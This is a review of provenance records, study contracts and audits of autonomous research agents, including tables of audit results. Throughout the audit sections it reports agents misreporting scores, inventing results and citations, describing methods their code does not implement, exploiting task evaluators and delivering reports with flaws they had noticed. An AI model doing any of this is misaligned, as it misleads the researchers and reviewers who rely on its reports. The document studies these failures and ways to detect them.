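*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C PROV vocabulary to cover calls to language models. For each call, the record holds the prompt, the reply, and the model's name, provider and settings. It also links the call to the tool that used the reply and to the ordinary computing tasks before and after it, and shows which machine ran those tasks. The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses a control setting for each layer based on simulation scores and its own earlier choices. One mistake can therefore affect every later layer. With the linked record, an engineer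 can trace a bad layer back to the decision that caused it.

RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of their contents. According to *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021), one crate can hold both the definition of a workflow and the record of a particular execution. A second party needs the execution record to see what actually ran, because the definition describes only the intended steps. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) presents the format's extension for run records. The 2021 plan for this extension required only the inputs and outputs of the whole workflow and made detailed traces optional, so a record with only the required information would not show which step produced a number.

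None of this ties a sentence in the report to its evidence, which is the gap Rasheed and colleagues found in trackers and agents' logs. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own entry, just like a file or a dataset. In one example, a draft states a score of 87.4. The claim's entry points to the metrics of run 7, where the score is 84.7, and a checking program adds the verdict "fail". If the agent corrects the claim, the old version and its verdict stay in the log.

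Yin and colleagues would record derivation and support as separate kinds of link, because a sentence may derive from an earlier draft without having any support in the data. They also want the log to include discarded candidates and human interventions. This is still a proposal, and they suggest testing whether such traces help reviewers find unsupported claims faster.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a working package, the .science file. It is a compressed archive containing the conversation, the work records, an RO-Crate description, the retained files, their checksums and a list of anything deliberately left out. Its developers tested it on a small session with a planted error. The agent first reported the mean of five numbers as 8 instead of 7, a reviewing model flagged the error, and the agent corrected it. The developers then made a third version without having it reviewed. When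 they exported the session and imported it into another project, the failed review was still attached to the first version, the successful review to the second, and no review to the third. A planned statistical test that the agent never ran was not recorded as completed after the import.

An ordinary folder with good documentation also contained enough information to answer all seven of the developers' questions about the session. The package's advantage is therefore that it keeps the connections intact when someone moves the work or shares only part of it, not that it holds more evidence.

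In a separate test, the developers took a script and its saved input from a package about clinical-trial records and ran the script offline, reproducing two result tables byte for byte. They could do this without repeating the agent's original session because the script makes no calls to a language model.

Much of what these formats store can be useful for inspection without helping anyone rerun the work.

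| Part of the record | Use in an inspection | Use in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and tool calls | Show what led the agent to a step | Saved replies can stand in for new calls to the model |
| Code, command, settings and seed | Show which method the agent used | Essential |
| Input data | Shows leaks, exclusions and duplicates | Essential |
| Software and hardware details | Help explain unexpected differences | Essential for the software, often important for the hardware |
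| Raw output | Allows comparison with the paper | Provides the value that the rerun should match |
| Links from claims to evidence | Show which value should support a sentence | None |
| Reviews and earlier versions | Show which version someone checked | None |
| Hashes and signatures | Reveal changes since the sealing | Confirm that the files are the original ones |

### Finding the runs that are missing

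A package can't reveal a missing run unless there is a list of the runs it should contain. Zhu and Chang therefore separate two questions. Sufficiency asks whether the evidence is enough to recompute a claim, and coverage asks whether the evidence includes every run that the experiment was supposed to have. They define a set of evidence E as sufficient for a claim c if

for all executions τ₁ and τ₂, φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

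Here φ_E(τ) is the part of an execution that E preserves. If two executions leave the same evidence but the claim is true of only one of them, the evidence is not sufficient. For example, if logs contain only final accuracies, a run with leaked test data and a clean run can leave identical logs, so the log doesn't show whether a score came from unseen reviews.

ClaimReceipt commits to a signed list of runs before the experiment starts, so a verifier can detect whether any listed run is missing from the results. Zhu and Chang listed 30 simulated trades, ran them, and then withheld the last result. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, because removing the final entry breaks no link. The verifier compared them with the list, found one missing and returned "inconclusive". A company that wanted to hide a trade could still keep it off the list, and in this test a single operator held all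 the keys.

The rules for what counts as sufficient must also be clear to outsiders. Zhu and Chang gave a language model their specification and asked it to predict the verifier's verdicts in 11 cases. Its answers matched in three. This was an informal follow-up to a failed test with a single model, so the model, rather than the specification, may be at fault.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, extend the advance list to the whole study. XCIENTIST's contracts cover single stages of work, whereas a study contract is a version of the full plan that a person approves before the agent begins. They write it as

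C_v = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

Q is the question and the scope of the claims, D is the data, A is the groups to compare, and M is the metrics and decision rules. R lists the expected runs, O the evidence the agent must deliver, and H the approvals. Π sets out which changes the agent may make along the way, so it can still adapt. For any other change, the agent must get a new approval or label the work exploratory.

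If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final report must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, not a new run. The scope limits which claims the report may include. For example, a study without tests at a second hospital could support a claim about a benchmark but not about hospitals in general.

According to Waks and Glocker, a reviewer who sees only the output cannot establish that the agent ran the approved study, that every expected run is accounted for, that the claims stay within the approved scope, or that someone with real authority approved the work. They argue that a package missing a certain file looks the same whether the contract requires that file or makes it optional, so the reviewer cannot tell which contract applies.

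They also created eight study packages and added one fault to a copy of each. A program that had the approved plan and a rule for each fault caught all eight. Eighteen language models reviewed the packages without the plan and flagged 104 of 144 faulty cases. The other 40 cases were abstentions or technical failures, and no model called a faulty package clean. Between 16 and 18 models caught each fault that left a contradiction in the package, such as mismatched hashes or unequal training budgets. Only two models noticed that the package did not declare how the data was split, and only one noticed a missing metrics file.

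This pattern fits the argument but does not show that the program is a better checker. The program had information about what to look for, while the models had less and were instructed to abstain when unsure. Waks and Glocker say a fair comparison would give both the same facts.

Study contracts also depend on the recorders described earlier, because an agent that can rewrite the observations can make any run appear to follow the plan. An agent that earns credit for following its contract may also propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. Waks and Glocker have built only part of the system and have not tested whether it leads to better research.

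### Private data, changing models and different hardware

One objection is that researchers often can't share their data. K-Veritas never sends the data anywhere, and a hash normally reveals nothing about a large file. But if a record contains the hash of a short value, such as a buyer's maximum price, anyone can hash every plausible price and look for a match, so Zhu and Chang add a secret random number before hashing. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, which lets an auditor read selected entries without seeing the rest. Yin and colleagues would hide a private entry's contents but not its existence, so that reviewers can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

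These methods protect the record but do not let everyone check the result. When Zhu and Chang withheld the private data in their test, the verifier could still confirm that no trade was missing, but it returned "inconclusive" for every economic claim. Checking those claims requires someone to see the data, so the realistic choice is between a trusted auditor and no recomputation.

Providers can also update or withdraw commercial models, so the same prompt may later produce a different answer or none. Waks and Glocker's own experiment has this weakness because it used model names that providers can point to newer versions. Zhu and Chang address the problem by saving the model's raw output and rerunning everything after it, which reproduced the choices and economic results exactly for 792 trades. This tests the later calculations, but it cannot show that the model would usually give the same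 answer. The problem mostly disappears when the agent only used a model to write a script, since the script runs without the model.

The last objection is that results can vary with the hardware. Keita and Homan reply that their guarantee covers what the computation produced at the time, not what a rerun would produce. Their record can name the processor, which helps explain differences between runs, although they would let companies leave this out to protect trade secrets. The two sides need to agree before a rerun on how much variation is acceptable, because otherwise they could widen the tolerance until the numbers match.

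## Surveys and rerun audits of finished papers

Few finished papers come with a sealed log or an approved study contract, so an auditor usually works with whatever files the authors released. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of systems released code and 38% released seeds or execution traces. Releasing either seeds or traces was enough to count towards the 38%, so some of those systems may still lack something a rerun needs.

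These percentages describe a small, hand-picked group of systems. Searches for work from 2023 to June 2026 returned 125 distinct records, and 35 passed screening. Many of the records were off topic because terms such as "autonomous" also matched papers on driving. The team coded the full text of 26 works, two of which were studies or position papers rather than systems. They also added five systems by hand for contrast, such as CAMEO, a materials-discovery platform that predates language-model agents. Without those five, eight of 19 systems release seeds or traces (42%), so the gap does not depend on them.

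One person labelled the systems, and a second relabelled ten of them. They agreed 90% of the time on released artifacts, but only 60% of the time on whether a system discloses how it selects its results. The second person read only abstracts, which rarely mention released files, so even the 90% agreement is weak evidence that the first person read the papers correctly. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether any of the released code runs.

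### Rerunning human researchers' code

Studies of human researchers' code suggest that much of it fails when rerun. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run some 860,000 of them. About 24% ran without an error, and about 4% reproduced the results saved in the file. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution*, ran more than 9,000 R scripts that researchers had deposited in Harvard Dataverse, a public data repository. On the first attempt, 74% stopped with an error. Automatically fixing problems such as file paths reduced this to 56%.

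These failures seldom show that a published number is wrong. A missing library stops a script whether or not its result was correct, and the Dataverse study counted the scripts that finished, regardless of whether they gave the published value. GitHub also holds a lot of coursework and practice code that nobody meant as research. When a rerun of an agent's paper fails, the auditor likewise still has to find out whether the paper is wrong or the package is incomplete.

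### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues reran the code behind papers written by ScientistOne and four open-source rivals. The rivals were the second version of The AI Scientist; AutoResearchClaw, a 23-stage pipeline; DeepScientist, a single agent with separate coding and writing skills; and AI-Researcher, a team of agents for surveying, coding and writing. Each system attempted five computer-systems problems three times, producing 15 papers. The problems included placing language models on graphics processors and scheduling database transactions. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

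The team applied four checks to every paper:

- Score verification. A model extracts the main score from the paper, and the auditors run the submitted solution on the task's official evaluator. They run it five times to measure the noise. The two scores must agree within 1% or within three standard deviations of the reruns, whichever is larger.
- Specification violation. Model judges read the code and vote on whether it breaks the task's rules, for instance by exploiting the evaluator.
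- Reference verification. A program looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and a model decides the near misses.
- Method-code alignment. Model judges compare the method section with the code and vote. Leaving out details is acceptable, and a paper fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

The auditors left one of the five problems, a load-balancing task called EPLB, out of score verification because its score depends partly on how fast the computer is. This reduced the check to 12 papers per system.

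| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | References not found | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

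ScientistOne did best overall, but on each check at least one rival came close or tied. DeepScientist was one paper behind on scores, AI-Researcher was two papers behind on methods, and The AI Scientist, like ScientistOne, had no invented references. The larger difference is that every rival did badly on at least one check. DeepScientist, for example, nearly always reported its scores correctly, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that its code did not contain.

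### Why the scores differed

In the clearest case, a paper by The AI Scientist on placing language models reported a headline score of 25.39, while the submitted code scored 22.79. The auditors found 25.39 in a summary file, as the result of an ablation that changed how the solver chose its starting point. The writing model had received summaries from every stage of the search, including the ablations, and misattributed the ablation's score to the submitted code.

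The AI Scientist mixed up runs in the same way in three other papers. Meng and colleagues describe this as cherry-picking, but one of the three papers reported a score 4.7% worse than its code achieved, so the writing model did not always report the best result.

The auditors' changes to the system may have contributed. The AI Scientist normally asks a language model to choose its best solution, partly on criteria such as plot quality. Meng and colleagues added a step that picks the highest-scoring solution instead, and they audited that solution without regenerating the papers. In all 15 runs, the paper and the audited code came from different points in the search. Meng and colleagues still consider the score comparison valid. Tracing 25.39 to an ablation supports them in that case, since a headline result should not come from an ablation whichever solution the system submits.

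Other mismatches had quite different causes, and several of them do not show that the paper was wrong.

| Cause | Example | Did the paper misreport? |
|---|---|---|
| Score from another run | 25.39 came from an ablation, and the submitted code scored 22.79 | Yes |
| Metric turned upside down | DeepScientist presented a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result looked like the best | Yes |
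| Wrong scale | AutoResearchClaw reported 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1, having used an internal measure | Yes |
| Different settings | A solver by The AI Scientist skipped its tuning step during the audit and scored 22.34, against 26.26 with tuning | Not necessarily, since the search had produced the higher score |
| Missing files | Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solvers needed helper files that were not in the submission | Unknown |
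| Different evaluator | AutoResearchClaw came with a modified copy of one task's evaluator | Unknown |
| Noise | Scores for scheduling transactions vary by 2–3% from run to run | Probably not |

It is therefore hard to say how many of the 18 failed papers misreported their results. For AutoResearchClaw, the main text attributes the mismatches to missing files, the modified evaluator and noise, whereas the appendix classes seven of them as confirmed errors by the agent. In one of the seven, the paper reported 12.74 although its code scored 26.24 on a task where higher is better, so the error can't have been an attempt to make the result look good.

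The appendix also lists 13 papers, some of them on EPLB, that name the right metric but give a value the rerun did not reproduce. In nine of these, the paper's value was better than the rerun's, by no more than 5%. If noise alone caused these gaps and were equally likely to raise or lower a score, all nine would favor the paper about once in 512 times. An agent that reports the best of several runs would produce this pattern. So would a slower computer at the audit, because EPLB rewards speed. The appendix does not give enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

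### Methods and references that did not exist

A paper can report a reproducible score but describe a method that its code doesn't implement. One AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling transactions reported a score of 3,311, about 3% above the average rerun. It attributed this score to a system called STAR, which was said to store conflicts as compact integers, estimate costs with a fast approximation and space out the most contested transactions. The code instead used ordinary Python sets, ran the full simulator every time and grouped transactions by a different rule. Rerunning it would roughly reproduce the reported score but would not test whether STAR works.

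Excluding The AI Scientist, the judges recorded 95 mismatches between methods and code in 25 papers. In about half of the mismatches, the code lacked a component that the paper described or replaced it with something trivial. In 39%, the code used a different kind of algorithm. Papers often described a search guided by a language model or a trained network when the code was a fixed procedure. One paper described 36 prompting strategies, but its code only reordered the columns of a table.

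ScientistOne's one failure, the "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that never called a language model, belongs to this group. An AI-Researcher paper on the same networking task used the same phrase for code that was also entirely conventional. The two systems have different pipelines but both run on Gemini, so the phrase may come from the model.

DeepScientist and AI-Researcher invented references because they cited from memory. DeepScientist is instructed to retrieve citations from scholarly databases, but in all 15 runs it wrote every reference from memory. AutoResearchClaw's three faulty references were all the same entry, a real paper under a wrong title, which came from a list its developers had compiled by hand.

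This check tests only whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The count for ScientistOne also looks incomplete. Its papers averaged 55 bibliography entries, which would total about 830, but the audit reports on 337.

### How much weight the audit can bear

ScientistOne's builders also designed the audit, and the system works to the standard that the audit measures. Before choosing its best run, ScientistOne discards solutions that its own check flags for breaking the task's rules, which gave it an advantage in the table's column on rule-breaking.

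The rival systems had to be adapted to tasks they were not built for. The AI Scientist is designed to train neural networks, and most of its first runs did so until the team rewrote its goals and 14 passages of its prompts. The auditors' template also put the evaluator in the system's code, and the system used it to tune its solutions, which accounts for most of its rule violations. AutoResearchClaw plans projects with several files, but the benchmark accepts only one, which partly explains the missing helper files. Meng and colleagues gave every system the same model and a generous budget, and repeated runs only after technical crashes. They say that the comparison is not a definitive ranking, and that The AI Scientist should be left out when comparing systems on rule violations and methods.

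The model judges are another weak point. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 75 papers and also judged the two checks that depend on reading code, so it may miss the kinds of errors it makes. The judges comparing methods with code noted deliberate score inflation in three of the 15 AutoResearchClaw papers, but those looking for rule violations passed all 15. One ScientistOne solution exploited its evaluator, but only one of five judges detected this, so the paper counts as clean. People reviewed every failure flagged by the other three checks and a sample of the judgements on methods. Nobody estimated how many failures the checks missed, and Meng and colleagues expect the true failure rates to be higher.

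The samples are also small. Even if the 12 papers were independent, 12 passes out of 12 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. All five tasks have an official evaluator that produces a score quickly, which most research questions lack.

These objections apply less to the individual cases, because the auditors traced them to particular files. The pass rates are better evidence of how these five systems behaved on this benchmark than of how often agents misreport in general.

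### Wrong claims and missing records

Wang and colleagues audited individual claims instead of whole papers. They compared their system, XCIENTIST, with The AI Scientist and two other research agents, EvoScientist and InternAgent-1.5, on three studies: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. For each claim that a system had accepted as established, they checked up to three things: whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the system ran the design it describes, and whether the experiments support the conclusion.

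The auditing process had a fixed budget for looking at evidence. It labelled each claim as supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable, and combined the last two into a single rate:

claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims checked

XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of study and question. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, while those of the other systems ranged from 10% to 100%.

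The name "drift" is misleading because most of what the rate counts is missing evidence. InternAgent-1.5 had a 100% drift rate on whether it had run the memory design it described, but the audit confirmed no mismatches because it lacked the records to check any of the 16 claims. Adding up the counts for all nine combinations separates missing evidence from confirmed mismatches. A claim can appear more than once in these totals if it raises more than one question.

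| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims that later proved to be mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

In the first round, EvoScientist had about the same share of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, just under 1%. The last column comes from a second round, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable claims. It found support for 135 of them and identified 35 more mismatches, only one of them in XCIENTIST's work. If the first-round mismatches stand, the total share of mismatched claims is 1% for XCIENTIST, 8% for EvoScientist, 14% for InternAgent-1.5 and 19% for The AI Scientist.

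A claim without records is usually true, but many false claims can go undetected when records are missing. An audit that counted only confirmed mismatches would have rated EvoScientist as highly as XCIENTIST, and one that treated all unverifiable claims as false would have been wrong about most of them.

This audit shares some weaknesses with the previous one. Wang and colleagues built the system that came out best, and each system was judged on its own claims, which may differ in difficulty. XCIENTIST also had about three times as many claims as any rival. Human reviewers checked 20 selected records and kept 14 of the labels. They changed five from unverifiable to supported after recovering more run records, and found that one mismatch label came from misreading the claim's scope.

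### Invented work across 100 research tasks

*MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 201 tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops, tested earlier agents and reported fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the inspected cases. That figure includes real numbers from invalid experiments as well as invented numbers, so it is not a fabrication rate.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, separate these problems and cover more fields. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks, telling the agent what was known and what remained puzzling but withholding the answer. Eight combinations of a language model and an agent program each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. A judging agent read each run's report, code, data and logs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

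In 72.1% of runs, the judge found code that differed fundamentally from the stated method. In 60.5%, it found at least one claim it could not trace to anything the agent had executed. These rates count runs, so a report with one untraceable claim counts the same as a report with many. The first rate may include some honest changes of plan, because the formal definition compares the code with the agent's proposal, not its final report.

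Made-up results were less common and depended far more on the model. The judge found them in three of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight combinations. Fei and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to remove unsupported claims, since the evidence against a claim is usually in the agent's own folder and the agent fails to check the claim against it.

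In one run, the agent, using GPT-5 mini, reported that removing half of a neural network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules for both the reduced network and the full one. The agent had halved the number in the text because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections. An evidence link from the sentence to the results file would have exposed the mismatch at once.

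In another run, on predicting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, the agent reported that a simple model had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. Linking the claim to its evidence would not have helped, because the arithmetic was correct. The problem was that the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent's own review section called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with it. In 82.5% of runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw but delivered the report without fixing it.

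Fei and colleagues tested the judge against experts on 50 runs. It found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 85% of the failures it reported. A single call to Claude Opus 5 with only the transcript reached 64% and 70%. Besides the files, the better judge had detailed instructions and worked in several steps, so the files may not explain the whole gain. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the categories, and the paper doesn't report agreement for each kind of failure, so figures such as 60.5% are approximate.

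In one example from the study, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, on whether environment or heredity shapes people's lives. The agent reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 assertions about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, each of which the agent had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although the downloads had been cut short. A model that graded the report without checking it against the code gave it the full score of 1.0 on every criterion.

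## Tracing individual numbers and statements to the run that produced them

An invented score and a real score from the wrong run can fail the same audit check, but they need different remedies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in papers from Into the Unknown, the benchmark in which an automated judge failed 114 of 135 submissions on integrity. The benchmark's release includes the agents' working folders and the judge's reasons, so the team could compare individual numbers in the papers with the agents' own result files.

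### What the judge failed

Lee and colleagues built the benchmark around 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions, and worked without a time limit.

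GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times on integrity, completeness and the scientist's own standard. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, and none did. Twenty-one papers met all the integrity criteria, including 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. If the integrity threshold had been 90% of the criteria, 31 papers would have met it, all from the same three agents.

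Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the judge's integrity verdicts by what each criterion tests.

| What the criterion tests | Share of verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
| The method in the paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to the records | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
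| Baselines are honest | 8% |
| Reporting is not selective | 5% |
| Results are not typed into the code | 1% |

In a typical failure, the paper reports 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, or ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. Such papers describe work close to what the agent did. The low rate for selective reporting may be an undercount, because a judge can only notice omitted runs if the agent recorded them. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were inadequate. Depending on the task, the required material included training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work.

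### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where unsupported numbers come from. For each number, the annotator saw the sentence or table cell containing it and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
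| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files under a different description. The sample overrepresented easily traceable numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. In one paper, the error reported for the proposed model was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the score reported for the proposed method was the baseline's. Other papers reported the result of a single seed as the average over several.

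Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical integrity failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention. The labels alone can't fully support this conclusion, because an invented value can match an unrelated number by chance. For example, one paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57. The only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, so the value was counted as having a wrong source, although the agent is unlikely to have copied it from there.

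To test how common such coincidences are, the team slightly shifted numbers from the papers to make them false, and 88% of the false values still matched an entry somewhere. An invented number would therefore usually be classified as "wrong source" too.

Coincidence probably doesn't explain all the matches. When the search leaves out bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, 72% of the false values still match something, compared with 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers (91%). Matches with a closely related quantity, such as the baseline's score on the same measure, are also hard to attribute to chance. The four-in-five figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of misattribution than as a precise measurement.

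Some of the six "not found" numbers came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not classify any of the six as fabricated.

### How the checker works

The simplest automatic check is to search the result files for the reported value. This search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the two labelled samples and 95% in the other, so it rarely catches misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that instead tests whether the words around a number in the paper match the words around the same number in the files. It uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files.

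The checker first extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, and evaluates those with at least two significant digits. A number's context is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. The checker ignores whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it would not detect an error such as a paper reporting ten seeds when the experiment used nine.

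It then collects numbers from machine-written files such as logs and result tables, leaving out the paper, the code and the agent's notes. The context of each entry is its field name, file path or log line.

The next step compares values. An entry u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u. In the earlier classifier example, the entry 0.8731 becomes 87.31, which is 0.01 away from the reported 87.3 and within the allowed 0.05. This tolerance is much stricter than the 5% in ScientistOne's check during writing, although that check has the advantage of using the log line the writer cited.

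For each match outside bulk data, the checker calculates how well the two contexts agree:

s(c, e) = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the claim, and E is the set around the entry. The top of the fraction counts the words they share. The bottom lowers the score for long, general contexts that share a few words with almost anything. Suppose the claim's words are "method", "test", "accuracy" and "reviews", and the entry's words are "run", "metrics", "test" and "accuracy". They share two of six distinct words, so the score is 2 / (√6 × √4), or about 0.41. Identical sets score 1, and a timer line with no shared words scores 0. The claim's overall score, S, is the highest score among its matches.

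A number can still get a good score by chance, so the checker repeats the process with ten decoys. These are false values made by moving the last digit of the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. For 87.3, they run from 86.3 to 88.3 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 87.3 itself. The checker then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (1 + number of decoys)

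If no decoy does as well as the reported value, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single decoy with an equal score raises it to 0.18. The checker then gives one of three verdicts:

- Certified, if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1.
- Untraced, if no entry outside bulk data has the value.
- Unattributed, if the value is there but fails either test.

In one example from the study, a paper reports that a measure of quantum entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value, and the better match is the field `half_chain_entropy_bits`, which contains 0.87487. It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for a model that works from raw sensor data. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number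 unattributed. The human annotators agreed, labelling the first number "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

### What a verdict is worth

The team set the two thresholds before labelling any numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims. Annotators had marked 78 of those 85 as traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the eight submissions reserved for the final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

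The checker certifies only an estimated 23% of all claims, and many of the rest are sound. Among the numbers it did not certify, an estimated 57% were traceable in the final test and 72% in the development sample. A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because one sentence reported several results. In 18, another entry scored higher than the right one. In the other six, neighbouring results had similar values and names. This could happen in the classifier example if the rival method's 86.5% were stored under the same field names as the 87.3%. One of the decoys for 87.3 is 86.5, which would then score as well as the true value, so the checker would not certify the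 correct number.

Descriptive names in result files make certification more common and more reliable. If every run saves its score as `test_accuracy` in an identically named file, the names don't identify which run a number came from, so an agent could report run 9's score as run 14's and still have it certified.

The two tests reduce different errors. Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score, which raises the share of accepted numbers that are traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test doesn't raise this share further, and it lowers the proportion of traceable numbers in the labelled sample that the checker finds from 60% to 49%. However, it helps the checker reject numbers that no run produced. With the context score alone, the checker would certify 19% of deliberately false values, and adding the decoy test reduces this to 1.3%.

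These results come from one benchmark and two annotators, both members of the research team. The annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator revised because a review done with an AI assistant found that they broke the written rules. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, each time towards "wrong source". The annotators may therefore have used "traceable" slightly too often, which would make the checker look better than it is.

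### A language model given the same evidence

A language model could do the same job without relying on exact words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the context of each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to choose one of the four labels. They compared the model with the checker on 129 numbers not used in tuning.

| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable numbers found |
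|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Of all 211 numbers, the model accepted 19 of the 53 that were unsupported, and the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as the model's main weakness, but the model also accepted about twice as many numbers overall as the checker did. On the 129 numbers in the table, about one in ten of each method's acceptances was wrong, and the model found nearly all the traceable numbers. By these figures, the model is more useful than the checker when only one of them is used.

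The checker costs almost nothing to rerun, shows the entry and score behind each decision, and finds the candidate entries that the model relies on. Combining the two works better than using either alone, since only one of the 52 numbers that both accepted was unsupported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to decide which remaining numbers a person should look at first.

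### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It finished on 99 submissions that contained claims, which had 14,577 numbers in total. Most of the others had result files too large to process. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For each of the other seven agents, the figure was between 8% and 17%.

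The team attributes this gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read each agent's files. They base this on the labelled samples, where the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents together. But the team chose about 40% of the labelled numbers from those the checker had certified, which makes these shares more similar across agents.

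The checker's overall performance also counts against their explanation. It finds only about a third of traceable numbers across the benchmark, but if it was as accurate as usual when it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, it must have found at least 70% of that agent's traceable ones. GPT-6 Astra's files are therefore probably much easier for it to read, and clearer field names may explain part of the gap.

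The judge failed Claude Opus 5.5 on only 14% of the criteria for traceable numbers, yet the checker certified just 14% of its numbers. The judge applies about 2.4 such criteria per paper, so it may check only the main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and the rest less reliably, but they have not labelled enough of its numbers to confirm this. Some of the uncertified numbers were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other results.

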